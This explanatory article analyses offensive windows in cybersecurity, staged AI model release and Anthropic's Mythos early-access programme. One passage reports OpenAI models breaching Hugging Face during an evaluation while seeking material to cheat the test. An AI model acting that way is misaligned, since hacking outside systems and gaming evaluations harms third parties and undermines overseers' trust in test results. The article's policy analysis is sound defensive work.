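# When attackers get a more capable AI model before defenders do: offensive windows in cybersecurity

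## What an offensive window is and what sets its length

In cybersecurity, an offensive window is the period in which attackers can use a new capability against systems that defenders have not yet protected against it. These windows have existed for as long as software has had flaws, but artificial intelligence has added a new way for them to begin. An AI model can be much better than its predecessor at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, which is called a capability jump. Defenders can benefit from the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. The effect of a jump therefore depends partly on who can use the new model first and how long others remain behind.

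### Flaws, fixes and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. NIST, the American standards institute, defines the term more broadly to include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are different skills, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating them. A model that spots a dangerous line of code still needs a working exploit to break in.

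A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Tim Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, stresses that a patch protects only those who install it. A patch can take a long time to reach users. For example, a chip maker may send its fix to a device maker, which then has to build it into a product before any owner can install it.

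A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or one that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Disclosed vulnerabilities go into a public international list, where each entry is called a CVE. Researchers who find a flaw commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after a set time. Google Project Zero (2019) allows the maker 90 days, but if a fix is released sooner, it publishes 30 days after the fix.

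According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), this arrangement gives defenders a lead only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, the maker patches it before somebody else rediscovers it, and working backwards from the patch to an exploit takes longer than installing the patch on most machines. The paper argues that AI is making all three conditions less likely to hold.

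The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes closed-weight models, which users reach only through an interface the developer controls, from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of hosted models add safeguards, including refusals, filters and monitoring, to stop the models from helping with dangerous requests. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who hold the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse, and that developers cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies.

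### The arithmetic of the window

Four quantities set the length of an offensive window. Let A be the date on which attackers get the capability, and a their conversion time, meaning the days they need to turn it into a working attack. Let D be the date on which defenders get it, and d their conversion time, which runs until a fix is installed and working. Attackers are ready on day A + a and defenders on day D + d, so

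window = (D + d) − (A + a)

whenever that number is positive. If it is zero or negative there is no window.

Some invented numbers help. Suppose attackers need 10 days and defenders 40.

| Who gets the model first | A | D | Attack ready | Fix installed | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | day 0 | day 0 | day 10 | day 40 | 30 days |
| Defenders, by 60 days | day 60 | day 0 | day 70 | day 40 | none |
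| Attackers, by 60 days | day 0 | day 60 | day 10 | day 100 | 90 days |

The same-day case matters most for release policy. Releasing a model to everybody at once looks even-handed, yet it leaves defenders exposed for 30 days because their work takes longer. Rearranging the formula shows how much help they would need:

window = (d − a) − (A − D)

When A − D is positive, it is the defenders' head start, the time they have a model before attackers get it or an equally capable one. A head start closes the window only if it is at least as long as the difference between the two conversion times, here 30 days. A ten-day head start would still leave 20 days of exposure. Developers can create a head start through early access, which means letting chosen defenders use a model before its general release or with fewer limits.

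A model that speeds up both sides can also lengthen the window. If it cuts the attackers' time from 10 days to 2, but the defenders' only from 40 to 36 because most of their time goes to testing and installing fixes, the same-day window grows from 30 days to 34. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April and concluded that new models had increased the speed and volume of vulnerability discovery without a matching gain in repair.

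The formula treats all defenders as one, but each system has its own d, and the window never closes for a system whose owner never installs the patch. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Owners who install the patch late are therefore also exposed to attackers who learned of the flaw from the patch itself.

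### Why defenders usually take longer

An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues assume this difference in length in their formal game about when to release a model. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that defenders must also secure everything they own, while attackers need to succeed only once. Defenders also need reliable tools, whereas an attacker who does not mind collateral damage loses little when a tool fails. And if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while an attacker can spend on attacking just one part.

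This does not always hold. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Defenders design the networks they protect and can watch what happens on them, attacks take time, and an intruder may have to get past several layers of defence. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour offence or defence, and CNAS likewise says that the balance is not predetermined. An offensive window requires only that, for a given flaw and a given defender, the fix takes longer than the attack.

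For many organisations that seems a safe assumption. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecom company Verizon's yearly study of breaches, reports that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American cyber agency lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so they describe defences before the new models had any effect. They also exclude the time before a patch exists. If a software maker used all of a 90-day disclosure period and a customer then took the median 43 days, d would be more than four months.

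The attackers' side is harder to measure. Google's threat analysts track the mean time to exploit, counted from the release of a patch. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation begins, on average, before a patch is available. This measure differs from *a* because it starts from a patch rather than from access to a model, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures do suggest that many defenders were already late before the jumps of 2026.

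### How a hostile party can be first, or equal

General release is the simplest route. It makes A and D the same date, so the window is d − a. Safeguards on a hosted model may delay A for as long as they work, but little stops attackers from using an open-weight model.

Attackers can also get a model by stealing its weights. A thief who copies them has the model without its monitoring, perhaps before most defenders have it. Leaks have the same effect, so a head start that depends on keeping the weights secret ends when they leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

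A hostile state could also train such a model itself rather than wait for someone to release one. According to Lohn's survey of attackers, states already have some of the most advanced and secretive hacking capabilities. If a state did train its own model, defenders might not know date A, or even that it had passed.

The attacker can be an AI lab's own model acting outside its instructions. In July 2026, an AI-driven intrusion hit Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried it out during an evaluation, while looking for material to help them cheat on the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Fortune (2026). For an unreleased model, A comes before any date when outside defenders could have had general access.

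Safeguards can open a gap if they bind only defenders. To analyse the intrusion, Hugging Face staff had to submit real attack commands to commercial models, but the providers' filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this an asymmetry problem, since no usage policy bound the attacker. D had not really arrived for these defenders, even though they were paying customers. Hugging Face adds that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

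### Where the idea came from

The idea of delaying a model's release so that others can prepare predates any model with serious hacking ability. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay gave OpenAI time to study risks and gave others time to adapt.

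OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, but cautioned that well-resourced groups are hard to observe. It also reported that outsiders had replicated the model and that one group had published a similar one before OpenAI released its largest version. OpenAI therefore could not control when its head start ended. It was unclear how the public should use that time, because no software patch can stop fake text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discussed staged release as a way to gain time and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

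*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines why outsiders catch up at all. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect.

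If a dangerous skill appears once a model's performance passes a threshold, the developers who spend most will reach it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By then, the leaders will have more capable models. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in models that anyone can use. Pilz and colleagues argued that protecting society depends on using this time well, for instance by having the leading models find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They also saw limits to this approach. Followers catch up when leaders reach a ceiling on useful performance, the theft or release of a model's parameters ends the lag immediately, and some fields may favour attack so heavily that a better model does little to help defenders.

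*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) moved the emphasis from slowing the spread of a capability to reducing the harm that follows from a given amount of spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. She argues against the view that the only answer to misuse is to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. She reasons that policy can keep track of the most advanced systems because they need enormous computing clusters, but it cannot long contain a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, because reaching that level takes less and less computing power. A task that needs a world-class cluster can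 often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

The buffer is the time defenders have to prepare, and the offensive window is the time they remain exposed if preparation takes longer than that. AISI has since estimated the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months. Toner's estimate was a couple of years, but she was describing how long a capability takes to reach a laptop.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited delay, such as keeping the newest models closed for a while. The other is better forecasting, which lets work begin before the capability arrives. Part of d then elapses before D. There is some evidence that forecasting can work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so. The leading models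 of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. But a coding test measures hacking ability only indirectly. On AISI's own cyber evaluations, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, so a defender who planned from the coding trend could still have been unprepared.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would then gain the capability without a new release that defenders could prepare for.

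## A game-theoretic model of when to release a model to defenders and attackers

The formula for the offensive window takes the dates on which each side gets a model as given. A laboratory that controls a new model can choose those dates, and Landolt and colleagues built a formal game to find the best choice. The players are the laboratory, one defender and one attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, in which the laboratory first commits to when each side gets the new model and the other two players respond. The defender and the attacker race over one to three flaws for 48 rounds of seven days each.

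### What the laboratory chooses

The laboratory chooses a number W, the number of rounds for which it withholds the new model from the attacker. Landolt and colleagues call W a window, but it measures the defender's head start and not the offensive window. The laboratory has three kinds of policy:

- Public release: W is zero, so both sides get the model at once.
- Pre-release: the defender gets the model at once and the attacker gets it after W rounds.
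- Embargo: neither side gets the model during the 48 rounds.

A side without the new model keeps working with the previous one. The laboratory wants to maximise

payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per round × rounds withheld from the attacker)

Defender welfare is the negative of the damage the attacker does, minus a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The delay cost represents what the laboratory gives up by holding the model back. There are only 50 possible choices, so Landolt and colleagues solve the race for each one and pick the one with the highest payoff.

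An embargo can hardly be the best choice under these rules. A pre-release lasting all 48 rounds delays the laboratory just as much and keeps the attacker on the old model for just as long, but it also gives the defender the new model. The game is therefore weak evidence against embargoes, especially since it leaves out the main reason for one, the risk that a model leaks from people with early access.

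### How the race works

The defender must detect the flaw and then build, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker must detect the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use in every remaining round. Each side attempts one step per round. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and a side that fails can try again in the next round.

Five of these probabilities depend on the AI model: those of finding a flaw, building an exploit, turning a shipped patch into an exploit, building a patch, and testing a patch. Shipping a tested patch always takes one round.

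The speed at which machines install a patch does not depend on the AI model. Landolt and colleagues use the security firm Edgescan's mean repair time for the software sector, which is about 63 days, or nine rounds. About 11% of machines therefore get the patch in each round after it ships. An exploit does one unit of damage per round while no machine has the patch. Four rounds after the patch ships, the exploit does 0.56 units per round, because 44% of machines have the patch by then.

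Shipping also gives the attacker another route, which is to build an exploit from the patch without having found the flaw first.

The race is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Each side can see the other's progress. These assumptions give each version of the game a single value, which Landolt and colleagues compute by working backwards from the last round.

### A worked example

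Nobody can observe the five rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI personas, all running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results and other evidence. The table gives the panel's average estimates, and its last two columns are calculated from them. A step that succeeds with probability p in each round takes 1/p rounds on average, so a side's expected time is the sum of 1/p over its steps.

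| Model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Exploit from patch | Build patch | Test patch | Attack ready (rounds) | Patch shipped (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
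| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds, including one round to ship.

Landolt and colleagues attribute their results to the attacker having an exploit before the defender ships a patch. On their own rates, this is true on average only from Opus 4.5 onwards. With GPT-4o and o4-mini, the defender ships first despite having more steps, because building an exploit is so hard for those models. The attacker has an advantage with all five models because of the time it takes to install the patch. Adding nine rounds for installation gives an offensive window of about 4.4 rounds when both sides use GPT-4o and 12.1 when both use Mythos Preview, so the window almost triples even though both sides get much faster.

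The next table shows the same calculation for four ways of assigning Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to the attacker and the defender. The last column gives the chance that the attacker has an exploit before the patch ships, assuming there is one flaw and each side always attempts its next step.

| Case | Defender uses | Attacker uses | Attack ready | Patch shipped | Fully installed | Offensive window | Attacker ready before patch |
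|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos | Mythos | 7.1 | 10.2 | 19.2 | 12.1 rounds (85 days) | 69% |
| Embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 10.5 rounds (73 days) | 58% |
| Pre-release | Mythos | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 19.2 | 7.5 rounds (52 days) | 45% |
| Attacker ahead | Opus 4.6 | Mythos | 7.1 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 15.1 rounds (106 days) | 80% |

Under public release, the exploit is ready after about 50 days and the patch ships after about 71. Pre-release reverses the order if the defenders' head start lasts long enough, because an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 needs about 82 days to finish the exploit. The offensive window still lasts about 52 days, since many machines do not yet have the patch when the exploit is ready. Because chance affects every step, the attacker still has the exploit before the patch ships almost half the time.

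Landolt and colleagues do not analyze the case in the last row, in which the attacker has the newer model. The attacker could be a thief who has copied a model's weights, or a hostile state that has secretly trained a better model. The exploit is ready after about 50 days, the patch ships after about 92, and full installation takes until about day 155. The window is three weeks longer than under public release.

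In this example, keeping Mythos Preview from attackers also matters more than giving it to defenders. Upgrading only the attacker from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview lengthens the window by about 32 days, while upgrading only the defender shortens it by about 21 days. This is because the panel thought Mythos Preview improved exploit building most, raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.26.

These averages ignore attacks developed from the patch itself. An attacker starting from a newly shipped patch would need another 3.4 rounds on average to develop an attack with Mythos Preview, and about 62% of machines would still lack the patch by then. With Opus 4.6, it would take 5.9 rounds, and about 35% would still lack it.

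### What the full game finds

Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and upgraded it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. When they kept the defender on Mythos Preview and moved the attacker back to Opus 4.6, defender welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. They conclude that defenders benefit from having a more capable model than attackers, rather than from both sides having a more capable model.

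When there are two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for releasing Mythos Preview is to give the defender a head start of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, this raises defender welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The delay reduces the laboratory's payoff by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so its payoff rises by about 2.3 overall. With one flaw, the best head start is only 12 rounds, or 84 days, probably because the defender can work on only one flaw per round and so needs longer to deal with two.

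Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the panel's estimates by drawing 150 random sets of rates for each step to a more capable model, based on how much the panel's estimates differed. Pre-release was the best policy in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. On average, it cut attack frequency by 41% for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini but by 14% for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

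The paper also tests which of the five rates matter most by changing one at a time from many starting points. Patch testing and patch generation had the largest effect on both attack success and defender welfare. Exploit building mattered most among the attacker's rates, and turning a patch into an exploit mattered least. Finding flaws faster can help both sides, because the attacker has to find them too, whereas faster patch generation and testing help only the defender.

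This test covered only the rates that depend on AI. In the worked example, installation takes nine of the defender's 19 rounds. Halving the installation time would shorten the offensive window by about 32 days, roughly the same benefit as keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6. Faster installation would also protect against attackers who start from the patch. In the game, they stop using that route once about 45% of machines get the patch each round, which would update everything in a little over two weeks.

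### How far to trust the rates

The panel used a method from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which adapts the Delphi study, a long-established way of consulting human experts. In a Delphi study, experts give separate estimates with their reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and revise their own. This panel consisted of five personas, including a malware reverse engineer and a compliance officer. Lorenz and Fritz also wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*, with two others.

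Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel by hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The estimates correlated strongly with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98). But a benchmark score is the share of tasks an agent completes, while the game uses the probability that an organisation completes one step in a given week. There is no record of that probability to check the panel's estimates against.

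The panel's spread is also a poor measure of how wrong the panel might be. In one of their tests, Lorenz and Fritz found that personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after reading the summary. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. They recommend using disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty, but the panel for the game used only GPT-5.1. The random draws also kept the game's structure and costs fixed. The 80 to 95% figure is therefore an estimate of how often pre-release wins if everything else in the model is right, and even then it is probably too high.

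Real repair times offer a rough check on the panel's rates, which imply that the average time from finding a flaw to shipping a patch falls from about 20 weeks with GPT-4o to 7 weeks with Mythos Preview. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research, the time from report to fix has not noticeably shifted. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, the median in the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, though that quarter covers only 28 cases. The comparison suggests that better models have not yet sped up repair as much as the panel supposed, but it does not refute the panel's rates, because these software makers may not have used the newest models. There is also some evidence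 of a larger speedup, since Chrome handled reports that name an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days.

The attacker's rates may be too low. Landolt and colleagues write that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen to hours, but the panel's rate for Mythos Preview implies more than three weeks. Even a rate of 1 would mean a full week, because each step takes at least one round, and a round is a week. If attackers need only hours, almost every machine will still be exposed when they are ready, and a head start before the patch ships would not reduce that exposure.

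On the other hand, the game assumes that the attacker goes after every flaw. Part of the panel's evidence came from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, cautions that these times apply only to flaws that somebody has exploited, which are now under 1% of all CVEs. A typical flaw may therefore do far less damage than it does in the game.

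### Why 168 days is not a recommendation

The length of the head start depends heavily on the delay cost, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.5 and settled on 0.05, chosen from the range where the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. At that value, the laboratory's loss from withholding the model for a week is a twentieth of the damage one exploit does in a week when no machine has the patch. A higher delay cost shortens the best head start. Pre-release remained the best policy for Mythos Preview throughout the range of delay costs they examined. They present their result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

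The payoff also counts all of the defender's losses as the laboratory's own. A real company would probably count only some of them and so choose a shorter head start than is best for society. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave closing it to later work.

### One defender and no rivals

The game has one defender, who can see exactly what the attacker is doing. Landolt and colleagues argue that this favours the defender under every policy, so it should not change which policy is best. Their argument is reasonable, but the assumption may still exaggerate the benefit of a head start, because a real defender cannot tell which flaws attackers are closest to exploiting and would spend some of the head start on the wrong ones.

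Because the game has a single defender, it also leaves out the question of who gets early access. In the game, a defender with the new model protects everybody. In practice, a laboratory gives early access to some organisations and not others, and a firm without access benefits only if it uses software that an organisation with access has fixed. The game also assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch, which is optimistic given Verizon's figures on repair.

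Landolt and colleagues' model also omits limits on how many flaws a defender can repair. It allows at most three flaws because the calculation becomes too large with more. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead treats repair as a queue that grows when AI finds flaws faster than staff can deal with them. The backlog makes it harder to sort urgent flaws from minor ones and leaves more of them open to attack. If a head start mostly improves discovery, the defender could end it with many known flaws still unfixed.

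The most serious omission is that attackers in the game can get the new model only from the laboratory. There is no rival developer, and nobody steals or leaks the weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds these possibilities. In Commey's model, a head start works only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before the public release and also before attackers get an adequate substitute from somewhere else. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

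μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The second factor approaches 1 as the head start gets longer, but the first does not change, so a longer head start cannot make up for defenders being slower than the attackers' other sources. In Commey's example, where μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless one would succeed no more than one time in nine (11.1%).

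This formula gives a 58% chance of success for the 168 days from *The Oracle's Gambit*, using Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers. Those rates are illustrative, not measured. AISI's estimated range for how far open-weight models lag in hacking skill includes 168 days, or about five and a half months. If a laboratory announced a head start of that length, open-weight models might catch up before it was due to end.

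In Commey's wider comparison, pre-release also looks less dominant. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 31%, while releasing open weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. They differ from the results of *The Oracle's Gambit* partly because Commey counts benefits of open release that the earlier game leaves out, such as reaching many more defenders.

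The most robust claim is that a head start helps if it really delays attackers and defenders use the time to get fixes installed. This does not depend on the panel's exact numbers, since a weaker model cannot make the attacker better off. Some field evidence also supports it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that after selected firms got early access to Mythos Preview, attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws those firms disclosed, although the data do not show whether users installed the fixes. The emphasis on patching over discovery is also robust, because it follows mainly from the number of steps defenders have to complete. The claim that equal access gives defenders almost nothing is less secure, because it depends on how much a new model speeds up each step, which nobody has measured.

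### The older economics of disclosure deadlines

The question of how long to give defenders predates AI. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker works on a patch. Too short a deadline exposes users before a patch exists, while too long a deadline lets the maker put off the work, and attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. The best deadline lies in between, and *The Oracle's Gambit* has the same kind of answer.

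*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) added an attacker who decides whether searching for flaws is worth the effort. Releasing an update reveals a flaw to the attacker, which is a loss if the attacker would not otherwise have searched. Disclosure can therefore be the best policy only when searching takes little effort, because the attacker would then search anyway. Landolt and colleagues start from this result. They reason that AI makes searching so easy that keeping individual flaws secret no longer protects anyone, and that the defender's remaining advantage is to have a better model.

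For Arora and colleagues, the deadline changes how quickly the maker works, but *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out this effect. The defender's rates in the game are the same whether the head start lasts two weeks or 24 weeks, so a longer head start never encourages anybody to put off a fix. If real firms do slow down when they have more time, the best head start is shorter than the game suggests. Under Commey's proposal, the laboratory would restore some of the pressure by tying early access to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems, as well as to a date.

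## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to selected defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations it had chosen. This was a real case of the pre-release policy in Landolt and colleagues' game, except that Anthropic had many defenders to choose among and its competitors could release a similar model at any time.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

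Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically to hack. Mosk attributes its hacking skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic's staff used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the early-access programme, lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg's code five million times without catching the problem.

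Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). No public benchmark was hard enough to measure this at the time, so Anthropic's case in April rested largely on the flaws themselves. It could describe only those that already had patches, so outsiders had little to check at first. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later that it knew of a flaw without revealing the flaw now.

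### Who got access and when

On April 7 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model and $125 per million it produces.

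Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it was publicly announced. Mosk dates the launch partners' early access to March.

On June 2 the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

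A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model that blocked dual-use cyber work, meaning tasks that can help either attackers or defenders. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without that block. The US government later used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations after government approval. Defenders can therefore lose early access before they have finished using it.

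In August, Anthropic gave its business customers indirect access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that runs the model on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit.

On October 6 the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

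| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

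Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for this tier together. Every tier bars extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Most participants must also let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse.

The tiers differ greatly in what they let a model do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 50 trials of a test that requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt for users outside the programme. With Defense Access they interrupted 46 trials, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. People can therefore have access to a model without being able to use its hacking ability,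 which makes it harder to say when a head start ends.

### How large the jump was

The law firm Stephenson Harwood recounts that people disagreed about Anthropic's claims from the start and that governments wanted independent verification. AISI got early access to the model and could compare it with older models on tests it had been running since 2023.

The most revealing of these tests was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

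With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps is a better guide to the size of the jump because it also counts progress in the failed attempts.

The simulation is also easier than a real attack because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence either way about its skill with industrial equipment.

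AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A developer can evidently make a model much more capable without announcing a new one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares the model with a longer trend. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time experts need. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but how far above is unclear because the test suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

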